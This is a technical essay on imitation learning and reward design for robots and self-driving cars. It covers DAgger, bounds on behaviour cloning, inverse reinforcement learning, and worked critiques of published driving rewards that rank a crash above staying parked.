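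| 40 seconds (T = 200) | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 200 seconds (T = 1,000) | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the task from 20 to 40 seconds doubles the number of bad steps if the robot can recover from its mistakes, and nearly quadruples it if the robot can't. Most real tasks are somewhere in between, depending on how easily the robot can recover. An error rate measured on the demonstrator's own data doesn't show where a task falls in this range.

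### Asking the demonstrator again

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts by letting an ordinary clone drive. The expert then labels each state the clone reached with the action they would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labels to the data, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats the process with that policy driving. After a few rounds, the data include the situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to.

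If a policy has an error rate of ε in the states it reaches itself, the bound becomes

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always limit the damage to three bad steps, u is 3, and the extra cost of the 20-second task is at most 0.3 instead of 10. If the first mistake sends a real car over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The two error rates also aren't quite the same thing. A simple policy may find it harder to match the expert in awkward states than on a clear road.

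With one lap of new data per round, the Super Tux Kart driver almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the player trained with DAgger travelled about 3,000 units through stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300, much further than the clone. The gain was much smaller in a handwriting test, where a program read words letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. Each guess was only a small part of the next input, so errors had less chance to build up.

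The Mario expert was a planning program that could label any state. For driving, a human expert has to choose a steering angle for a car somebody else is driving, and the car must drift towards the kerb before there is anything to label. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that this kind of access to an expert is often costly or infeasible, and that learning from a fixed set of recordings remains the dominant approach.

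### When cloning avoids the growth

Foster and colleagues found that the quadratic growth is often avoidable without further questions to the expert. They consider cloning with the log loss above when the expert always acts the same way in a given state and some policy in the set Π that the learner searches matches the expert exactly. With n demonstrations, the clone's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most

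8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies in the set. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for success, the clone's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, even if the task takes all day. If the robot can instead earn up to 1 at every step, R grows with the length, so the loss grows in proportion to length but not to its square.

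The improvement comes from counting trajectories that contain a mistake instead of counting every mistake. The clone and the expert take the same actions and reach the same states until their first disagreement, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving. The expert's recordings are therefore enough to estimate it. A trajectory with a disagreement can lose at most R.

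The result depends on using the same policy parameters at every step, as most robot learners do. If the learner fits a separate rule for each step and there is reward at every step, the quadratic growth returns, and querying the expert can help again. With reward at every step, the growth also returns in the worst case if the expert acts partly at random, which matters for robots because people rarely do a task the same way twice.

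Robots also have to choose quantities such as angles and forces, and a clone will almost never match the expert's exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that these errors can compound exponentially. If an error grows by 10 per cent per step, a hundredth of a millimetre becomes 14 centimetres after 100 steps. They prove that exponential growth can occur even when small disturbances die away by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable, provided that the clone is smooth and predictable too.

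Simchowitz and colleagues' proof uses two possible worlds that the demonstrations don't distinguish. Each has its own expert, who keeps that world steady but would destabilise the other. The robot could stay safe in both by doing nothing, but then it wouldn't be imitating either expert. Whatever it does to match the expert may amplify errors in the world it is actually in. The argument covers every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than every policy they trained.

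This is a worst case. When Foster and colleagues trained clones of a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, the clones' shortfall did not grow with the length of the walk. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert's corrections keep the system stable.

They also suggest avoiding the problem with a more complicated policy, which roboticists already do. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before observing again. Lazzati and colleagues report that nearly every large robot-learning project since 2023 has used it. To find out why it works, they trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose one action at a time from an observation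 several steps old did as well as chunking. A person's action was easier to predict from the view ten steps earlier than from the current one, presumably because people take time to react.

A robot acting on an old observation also can't respond to an error it has just made, which helps if its response would have been wrong. But chunking does not teach it to recover. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to robots' actions and measured whether the errors grew. Neither finishing the chunk nor planning again consistently shrank the errors. Goyal recommends explicitly training on disturbances, which is close to what DAgger does.

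### Matching what the expert accumulates

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward behind the actions. Abbeel and Ng assume that the designer can list k features of a state, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit something. Each feature φ has a value between 0 and 1, and the unknown reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w · φ(s), with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals it accumulates on average:

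μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

Since the reward is linear in the features, the policy's expected return is just w · μ(π). If the robot's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|w · μ(robot) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(robot) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε.

This holds for every permitted w, so the robot can do nearly as well as the expert without knowing what the expert wanted.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for reward weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to a list, then looks for new weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list. When the margin falls below ε, at least one policy on the list must be within ε of the expert under the true reward. The designer can inspect the list and pick one, or have the robot choose one at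 random at the start of each attempt, with probabilities that bring its average feature totals close to the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng tried this in a simulator in which a car drove along a motorway at 25 metres a second, faster than all the other traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. The algorithm used 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The "nice" style avoided collisions and preferred the right-hand lane, while the "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible. The researchers ran the algorithm for 30 rounds per style, then chose a policy for each by inspection.

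The table shows roughly how much of the time each feature was present for those two styles.

| Feature | Nice, demonstrated | Nice, learned | Nasty, demonstrated | Nasty, learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| Left lane | 13.3% | 9.0% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| Middle lane | 20.3% | 22.9% | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| Right lane | 59.8% | 60.4% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
| Off the road, right | 6.6% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

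The nice driver closely matches the demonstration. Its distance on these features is about 0.05, so no permitted set of weights could make the two drivers' rewards differ by more than 0.05 per step. The nasty driver is about 0.19 away, mostly because it spent less time in the middle lane than the demonstrator, though it hit cars about as often. Abbeel and Ng judged that all five learned drivers reproduced the demonstrated style. The learned weights usually made sense too, penalizing collisions in the nice style and rewarding them in the nasty one.

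Two minutes of driving is far less data than the theoretical guarantee requires. With 15 features and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula requires about 19,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95 per cent probability, a return that differs from the expert's by at most a tenth of the maximum possible return. The experiment therefore suggests that the method can work with far less data, at least in a simple simulator with well-chosen features.

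### When the expert isn't consistent

A real driver doesn't always take the best route, even by their own standards. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by making better trajectories more likely instead of certain:

P(τ) ∝ exp(w · φ(τ)),

where φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the trajectory τ. Many probability distributions match the demonstrator's average features. This one has the most entropy, meaning that it spreads probability as evenly as those averages allow and adds no other preference.

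Suppose two routes lead to a station. Route A is 10 miles long with 2 left turns, and route B is 12 miles long with none. If the weights are −0.5 per mile and −1 per left turn, A has a return of −7 and B has −6. Under the model, B is then about 2.7 (e¹) times as likely as A, so its probability is 73 per cent.

If the driver takes B nine times out of ten, the algorithm must adjust the weights. The slope for each weight is the driver's average for that feature minus the model's. The driver averages 0.2 left turns per trip and the model 0.54, so the algorithm increases the penalty for left turns. The driver also averages slightly more miles than the model, so the algorithm reduces the penalty per mile. When the averages match, B's return is 2.2 higher than A's, which makes B nine times as likely as A.

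A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues computed the averages by working backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start. They fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features that covered road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. On 7,403 trips left out of the training data, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's. Choosing the fastest route gave 72.4 per cent, so the learned model did better, but most of its accuracy could be achieved just by assuming that drivers want to save time.

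### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If the reward is zero everywhere, every trajectory has the same return, so all behaviour is optimal, including the expert's. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy and suggests choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This produces a usable reward, but the expert's demonstrations don't show that it is the right one.

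The maximum-entropy model excludes the zero reward in the station example, because a driver who cared about nothing would take each route half the time. Many other rewards are still possible, and all the weights below fit the nine-to-one split equally well.

| Weight per mile | Weight per left turn | Return of A | Return of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | −1.6 | −8.2 | −6.0 |
| 0 | −1.1 | −2.2 | 0 |
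| 1 | −0.1 | 9.8 | 12.0 |

The weights in the bottom row describe a driver who prefers longer journeys. On another trip, where the choice is between a 5-mile and an 8-mile route, both without turns, the top row's weights give the shorter route a probability of 82 per cent and the bottom row's give it 5 per cent. Observing more trips to the station would never show which weights are right.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. One source of ambiguity is potential-based shaping, which changes the reward without changing the best policy, and another is chance. Suppose a delivery robot's shortcut gets the parcel wet half the time. A reward of 2 for a dry parcel and 0 for a wet one averages 1, the same as a reward of 1 for either,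 so both lead to the same behaviour. In a rainy month, when nine parcels in ten get wet, the averages are 0.2 and 1, and under the first reward the robot may need to take a different road.

Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to an acceptable result. A robot that will work where the demonstrator worked may not need the true reward, but one that has to plan somewhere new might. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or with different discount factors, can help determine the reward. In the station example, watching the driver choose between the 5-mile and 8-mile routes would be enough to distinguish the three rows.

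### What the designer still chooses

Someone still has to choose the features that the robot's reward can depend on. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) follows common practice and assumes that these features are given, so the robot only has to learn their weights. If no feature mentions cyclists, no set of weights can make the car give them room. Abbeel and Ng prove that their method degrades gradually as the true reward gets further from any weighted sum of the features, but this gap could be large if the missing feature describes a person. In their tests on a grid world with 64 regions, the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when the researchers told it which regions carried a reward.

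Cloning doesn't need reward features, but it does need the observations the demonstrator used. If a driver brakes because of something in the mirror and the recording has only a forward camera, the braking looks random. Inverse reinforcement learning also requires a way to work out what the robot would do under each candidate reward. Abbeel and Ng used a simulator for this, and Ziebart and colleagues used a map of more than 300,000 road segments.

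The designer also chooses whose driving to record, which settles some of the same questions as choosing the weights, though less visibly. Ziebart and colleagues learned a single set of preferences for all 25 taxi drivers, so their model describes paid drivers in one city and may not suit a nervous passenger. People may even want a car to drive more cautiously than they do.

Demonstrations also need to cover the situations a robot will face. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a person who shows a car how to merge in front of several other vehicles. The car later meets an aggressive driver, follows the examples closely and has an accident. The demonstrations were all correct, but none included an aggressive driver.

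Acting well may not be the best way to teach. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a person can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple, before a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. Working alone, the person would do best to make two paperclips. But a robot that started with no idea of the values would then estimate that a paperclip is worth 0.75 on average and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to the person, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The person should instead make one of each, which loses 0.02 at first but shows the robot that the two are worth about the same. A good teacher therefore has to consider what the robot will infer, which an expert recorded doing ordinary work does not do.

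Finally, someone has to judge the result. Abbeel and Ng could not score their five drivers because nobody had written down a true reward, so they compared feature totals and watched the cars. Knox and colleagues found no rigorous method for judging whether one driving reward serves people's interests better than another, and learning the reward from demonstrations doesn't supply one. A robot arm is much easier to check. Lazzati and colleagues compared their policies by success rate, but this required a test for success, which amounts to a sparse reward.

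### Is that still easier?

A designer who uses demonstrations must still specify some things, but these choices are arguably easier than those needed to write a reward. It takes less insight to mount a camera that can see cyclists than to decide how many seconds of delay a cyclist's safety is worth. A driver who slows down beside a cyclist has already made that trade-off, so the designer only has to make sure the recording includes it.

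Designers also have less need to list features themselves. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) had a program build reward features automatically and compared it with Abbeel and Ng's method on a new stretch of simulated highway. Neural networks can now learn directly from camera images. Lazzati and colleagues describe how researchers have combined such networks with large collections of human demonstrations to train robot policies that can carry out many tasks. With enough people and places in the data, the quirks of one demonstrator matter less, and the robot is more likely to have seen a situation like its current one.

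Learning from demonstrations helps with the difficulty of choosing features and weights, but it helps less with coverage, meaning whether the data includes the situations the robot will face. A network can't learn about something its sensors missed, and a large dataset of competent work can contain very few examples of recovering from mistakes. The Super Tux Kart clone had this problem on a small scale, and another hundred clean laps would not have fixed it. The designer can record people starting from bad positions, or let the robot make mistakes and ask for corrections, but must still decide which mistakes to prepare for.

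## Driving: hand-written rewards that rank drives wrongly

Knox and colleagues tested reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and found that most gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. The researchers who wrote those functions presumably didn't want that ranking, but they were trying to score driving, and people have never agreed on how to do that.

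### Why driving has no agreed score

Knox and colleagues name eight kinds of outcome that a driving reward should cover, including progress, collisions and effects on the world outside the car. These would be hard to combine even if only one person's opinion counted. A passenger, a taxi company, a regulator and a cyclist will weigh them differently, and the right weights may also vary with a region's driving culture. An ideal design might need many reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input.

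Feedback also comes late, because much of the value of a drive depends on how it ends. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 12,000 in a twenty-minute drive, so a reward given only on arrival would be very sparse. Designers are therefore tempted to add intermediate rewards, known as shaping, such as a reward for staying in the middle of the lane.

Regulators have to measure driving too, but their measures are narrower. California requires companies to report how far their cars travel per disengagement, which is when the automation switches off or a safety driver takes over. Companies must also report every collision, and people sometimes use these reports to calculate miles per collision. A nervous safety driver who takes over early lowers the distance per disengagement and may raise the distance per collision. Each measure covers only distance and one type of bad event, which are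 two of the eight kinds of outcome.

### Progress, lawfulness and comfort

Knox and colleagues tried to write three individual reward terms to see how hard each one was. Progress looked the easiest. At each step, the car could receive a reward equal to the fraction of the route it has just covered, so that a complete trip adds up to 1. But a car that always stops halfway would then average 0.5 per trip, the same as a car that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Knox and colleagues would much rather commute in the second car, because it never strands them partway.

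Rewarding only arrival has a different fault. It treats a drop-off round the corner from the destination the same as one ten miles away. The value of a partial trip to a passenger depends on what they planned to do at the destination. Someone going to a chemist's may need urgent medicine or just want a snack, and the car is unlikely to know which.

The obvious measure of obedience to the law is the penalty for each offence, but penalties include fines, court time and occasionally prison, with no agreed way to convert between them. They also leave out harm to other people, and a designer who adds that harm may count it again under collisions. Someone would also have to encode the traffic laws of every region. If the reward term covers only penalties the driver incurs, speeding goes unpunished wherever nobody is checking.

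Passenger comfort is the vaguest of the three. If a driver brakes later than you would, you may spend a second wondering whether they have seen the queue ahead. That makes the ride unpleasant, but a reward term for collisions would not capture it. The car could ask for a rating after each trip, but self-reports are biased and passengers may not want to answer every time. Knox and colleagues suggest tracking whether passengers use the service again, though that would presumably also depend on the price.

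Even when all the terms of a reward have been written, a weighted sum may be the wrong way to combine them. If success means arriving without a collision, no amount of progress should make up for a crash. One proposal is to express every term in money so that they can be added. Some prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which puts the cost of a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. Knox and colleagues were surprised at how easy some outcomes were to price, but they knew of nobody who had trained a car on such a reward.

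### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily chose 10 for close study, asked the researchers who wrote them for missing details, and then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five reveals a flaw in the reward function, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

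| Check | What counts as a failure | What the survey found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Extra reward for a way of driving, with no assurance that it does no harm | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| 2. Order of preference | A worse drive gets a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 testable rewards |
| 3. Tolerance of risk | Driving beats staying parked at a collision rate that people would reject | 9 of 9 |
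| 4. Loopholes | A trained car earns reward through a pattern of unwanted behaviour | No blatant cases, one mild one |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Something that matters has no term | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count given |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until the trained car looked right | All 8 teams that described their process |
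| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the discount factor, step length or similar details | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that some of these verdicts are matters of judgement. Whether a term counts as shaping depends on what the designer really wanted, and the result for missing outcomes depends on whether their list of eight outcomes is the right one.

The shaping terms penalised cars for changing lanes, for not steering straight and, in one paper, for having the turn signal on. Such terms can discourage good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, makes a car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the eight closely studied papers with shaping, none separated the shaping from the reward for what the designers wanted, and none discussed any guarantee that the shaping was safe. Only one discussed harm caused by its shaping.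 Its cars, in a racing game, failed to take the best line partly because the reward favoured the middle of the track, which is the mild loophole in the table.

A reward term for an outcome people care about can also discourage a good manoeuvre. For example, a penalty for fuel use counts against accelerating out of danger. But if the penalty is weighted correctly, it is tiny compared with the penalty for a collision, so the car accelerates anyway. A penalty for leaving the middle of the lane has no correct weight in this sense, because nobody wants a centred car for its own sake.

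Knox and colleagues suspect that the rewards lack blatant loopholes because of trial and error, since a designer who saw a car driving in circles would change the reward. They accept trial and error for tuning shaping rewards that the designer has defined separately, and when watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is. Trial and error probably does little to reveal that a reward ranks crashing and staying parked in the wrong order, because a designer who watches a trained car drive never sees the two compared.

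### A crash that scores 501 points

CARLA is an open-source simulator of town driving that several of the surveyed teams used. To demonstrate it, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, trained a car by reinforcement learning with the reward

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo,

where Δ is the change since the previous step. The distance travelled towards the goal, d, is in metres and the speed, v, is in kilometres per hour. Collision damage is c, and s and o are the fractions of the car that overlap the pavement and the opposite lane.

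Take a drive of 1 km that ends in a crash halfway. Knox and colleagues assume that the car is doing 60 km/h, that it has just left its lane completely and that the damage is total, which they score as 1. The return is then

500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 × 1 − 2 × 1 ≈ 501.

A parked car gets a reward of 0 and a completed trip gets 1,003. The damage itself lowers the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

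The assumption about damage is open to question. Dosovitskiy and colleagues say that s and o lie between 0 and 1, but they describe damage only as the cumulative impact from collisions. They also suggest that their car hit few pedestrians because of the "large negative reward" for doing so. A penalty of 0.00002 points would not be large, so the damage scale probably went well above 1. For the crash to rank below staying parked, however, the damage would have to exceed 25 million units. If the unit were kilograms times metres per second, a 1,500 kg car at 60 km/h would score about 25,000 and lose half a point. The ranking therefore probably holds, although the exact figure of 501 is uncertain.

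Every term in the formula also measures a change, so without discounting the return depends only on the starting and ending states, as with the potential-based shaping described earlier. A car that mounts the pavement loses 2 points and regains them when it returns to the road, even if it has driven 900 metres among pedestrians. With discounting, it regains less. At ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, half a minute on the pavement reduces the return by about 1.9 points, still less than the reward for two metres of progress.

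The car trained on the hand-written reward drove badly. On the hardest task, in the town where it had trained, it reached its destination in 7 per cent of attempts, compared with 83 per cent for a policy cloned from demonstrations. It drove onto the pavement once every 0.75 km on average, compared with once every 12.9 km for the clone. The reward can't explain the whole gap, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues couldn't run an extensive search for good learning settings, and they trained the clone with safeguards against overfitting that the other car lacked. The comparison is also weaker evidence for human demonstrations than it seems, because 80 per cent of the demonstrations came from an automated driver with access to hidden information, such as the positions of other cars. The researchers also nudged the steering at random while recording, so the data included recoveries.

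The same comparison gives similar results for other rewards in the survey. In the table, the second town reward gives points for speed at every step, and the crowd consists of pedestrians around a slow-moving car.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town, CARLA's original reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, points for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
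| Motorway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Junction without traffic lights | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crash in the crowd, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, but their formula gives −2,342, and their later results require that figure.)

In the second row, a car at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second and loses 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, so it earns the penalty back in less than a fifth of a second. Under the roundabout reward, earning it back takes about as long. The severity of a penalty depends on how it compares with everything the car earns on the way, though the designers may well have thought of 100 points as severe.

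All seven rewards that ranked the crash above staying parked included shaping, and the two that passed, for the junction and the crowd, had none. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because rewards for speed or progress at every step add up over a drive, while the collision penalty applies only once. One of the seven was for a racing video game, which doesn't really need to meet the standards of a public road.

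### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still favour a very dangerous driver. To find out how dangerous, Knox and colleagues look for the indifference point, the probability of success p at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected return:

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked),

where G is the return. If the car's chance of success is any higher than p, the reward favours driving.

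The junction reward comes from Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated car starts from rest and must cross or turn through traffic. It gets +1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Suppose a crossing takes 50 steps and a parked car gets 0. Success is then worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a crash halfway is worth −10 − 0.25 = −10.25, so

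0.5p − 10.25(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 10.25/10.75 ≈ 0.95.

At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) = 20.5 crossings per crash, plus half a crossing before it crashes. Knox and colleagues estimate the path at about 20 metres, so the car would travel 21 × 0.02 = 0.42 km per collision. If it could travel any farther than that per collision, the reward would favour sending it out.

Knox and colleagues make two assumptions that affect the answer. They assume that the car takes 20 steps to get through a junction. Isele and colleagues found that their trained cars took 22 to 36 steps on average (4.4 to 7.1 seconds) at most junctions, and about 50 at a busy six-lane crossing. Knox and colleagues also assume that the parked car is penalized for every step until the 20-second time limit, which adds up to −1.

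| Steps to cross | Return if parked | Indifference probability | Distance per collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.42 km |
| 20 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.26 km |
| 20 | −1 | 0.83 | 0.11 km |

A return of 0 for the parked car suits the decision whether to send it out at all, because a car that never leaves the garage loses nothing. A return of −1 suits the decision whether to go or keep waiting at the junction, where the car is already losing points. The penalty for waiting also makes the reward sensitive to the time limit, which few people would think of as a safety setting. Some of the experiments had a limit of 60 seconds, so a car that never moved would lose 3 points. Going would then have a higher average return than waiting even if about one attempt in three ended in a crash.

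Knox and colleagues estimated how far different groups of Americans drive per police-reported collision. For drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, they multiplied the age group's collision rate by 37, which gives roughly 2,000 km per collision. The strictest of the nine rewards, the one for driving through a crowd, has an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashes as often as the drunk teenagers would therefore score higher by driving than by staying parked.

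The comparison is rough because police reports miss minor bumps that a simulator would count, and the junction reward covers only the 20 metres where a collision is most likely. But if a car met one such junction per kilometre and never crashed anywhere else, then at 21 crossings per collision it would still drive only 21 km per collision, about a hundredth of the drunk teenager's distance.

A car trained with a tolerant reward can still drive safely. In four of the five kinds of junction, the better of the two cars that Isele and colleagues trained had 7 collisions in 40,000 attempts. Avoiding a crash still raises the return, and at a junction with a clear view it usually takes only a short wait. But a collision in place of a success lowers the return by 11 points, so a 1% chance of one lowers the expected return by 0.11, as much as waiting 2.2 seconds does. If avoiding that risk takes a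 longer wait, the car gets a higher expected return by taking the risk.

Isele and colleagues also tried junctions where large objects blocked the view. With objects 30 metres long, a trained car that could creep forward before going succeeded in 92.8 per cent of attempts and crashed in 7.1 per cent, taking 11.7 seconds on average when it succeeded. A hand-written rule that also crept forward never crashed, but it took 28.6 seconds and ran out of time in about 16 per cent of attempts. Without discounting, the trained car's average return is about −0.35 and the rule's is about −0.84, so the reward ranks a driver that crashes about once in 14 attempts above one that never crashes. The test was harsher than a real road because the other cars couldn't brake, but most people would surely still choose the slower driver.

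Isele and colleagues wrote that a zero collision rate is very important, and that shaping a reward to achieve it is known to be difficult. They did not present these cars as ready for the road.

### Would a heavier penalty stop the car from moving?

A larger penalty for collisions is the obvious remedy, but the car may then stay parked, as in the earlier example of a twenty-minute trip. This is a serious problem with CARLA's reward. A kilometre of progress earns about 1,000 points, so moving the indifference point to 2,000 km per collision on 1 km trips would require a collision penalty of about 2 million points. A learner that crashes every 10 km would then lose an average of 200,000 points per kilometre. Staying parked would be the right policy for a driver that bad, but it would also prevent the learner from improving.

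Knox and colleagues reply that the objection is about how to train the car, whereas the reward function should define good driving. A penalty that suits a beginner will be too small once the car has improved. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, which could come from demonstrations. Another option is to begin with a small penalty and raise it in stages to its true value. For example, a learner that crashes every 10 km earns about 10,000 points between crashes, so a penalty of 5,000 would discourage crashing and still leave driving worthwhile. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the earlier leniency no longer affects which policy is best.

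This seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues didn't train a car this way. They leave it to future work to show that a car can learn from a reward that passes their first three checks.

### Rewards since the survey

Later papers design rewards in many of the same ways. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives a car 1.5 points per unit of distance along the lane, up to 0.5 for speed, 10 for reaching the target and −5 for a collision. A car that travels more than three and a third units before crashing therefore earns more points than the crash takes away. If the unit is the metre, that distance is less than the length of the car. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still penalises distance from the centre of the lane, alongside rewards for progress and speed.

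Adding more terms doesn't settle the trade-offs either. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists at least 16 parameters, including a base penalty of 5 for a collision, a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling and a reward of 2.75 for braking for an obstacle ahead. If the idling penalty applies at every step, two steps of it add up to a penalty of 7, more than the base penalty for a collision. The paper keeps some preferences, such as comfort, as objectives separate from the core reward. Knox and colleagues see promise in this kind of approach because people can choose some weights after training, for example when the price of fuel changes, although someone must still choose them.

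*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds that researchers give too little attention to designing the reward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that researchers usually merge several goals into one number, which hides the trade-offs, and test only a few hand-made variants.

### Finding the roads where a reward fails

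Knox and colleagues' checks need only arithmetic, but they test a reward on drives that somebody has already thought of. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have a program look for the road on which a designer should test the reward next. Their method applies inverse reward design to each reward the designer writes. It keeps 500 guesses at the true weights, considers 64 possible roads and picks the one with the largest expected value of

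H(w | designs so far) − H(w | designs so far and a design for the new road),

where H is the entropy of the program's guesses about the true weights w. The designer sees how the car would behave on that road, revises the reward, and the program picks another.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated three-lane road, where a car had to merge into the left lane past two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six terms, for speed, control effort, position in the lane, closeness to cars, closeness to obstacles and leaving the road. They began with simulated designers whose true reward they knew, so they could measure how far each design fell short of it. Roads chosen by their method led to better rewards than roads chosen at random or roads that looked hardest, meaning those with cars and cones closest to the learner.

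Some of the most useful roads for finding flaws in the reward looked easy. On one road with just two other cars, the current reward made the car crash. A designer who tests only on roads that look dangerous could easily miss a failure like this. Crowded roads exposed fewer failures, probably because earlier rounds of design had already dealt with the problems they pose.

He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts had ten minutes to get used to the six terms, then designed rewards over four rounds with each of the three ways of choosing roads, which produced 36 designs. Nobody knew the true reward this time, so He and Dragan counted seven kinds of failure in the resulting cars: driving too fast, driving too slowly, harsh control, hitting a car, hitting an object, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane. The designs made with their method had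 the fewest failures on average.

He and Dragan argue against searching directly for roads on which the car fails one of the seven tests, though this may seem simpler. Some of the drives that the experts rated worst passed all seven, including several in which the car narrowly avoided a collision. Tailgating would also pass. Slamming on the brakes at the sight of an accident is the right thing to do, but it would fail the test for harsh control. The tests have the same weakness as a reward function because somebody had to write them in advance.

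The experiment was small, and a merge past two cars and two cones is much simpler than city driving. The method also assumes that some set of weights gives the desired behaviour on every road, and that the designer will recognise that behaviour on sight. Roboticists from one university may agree fairly easily on what a good merge looks like, but a passenger who is late for a train may disagree with a cyclist in the next lane.

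## Driving: self-play, human recordings and the two combined

A car can learn to drive well in simulation even when its reward tolerates a high risk of crashing. In GIGAFLOW, a driving simulator from Apple, a car at the most cautious setting gets 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 4.67 for crashing at 60 km/h. Ignoring discounting and some much smaller terms, a car that crashed on one trip in six would still score higher than one that stayed parked, so this reward fails the same check on risk as the ones in Knox and colleagues' survey. Yet *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trained car travels more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation.

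That car learned without any recordings of people. Most teams that train cars to drive from camera images still have them copy human driving, and some recent work adds a small amount of human data to self-play.

### Practising against copies

In self-play, every other road user is a copy of the learning policy, so the traffic gets more skilled as the car does. GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users heading for random destinations. A full run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, and costs less than $8,000.

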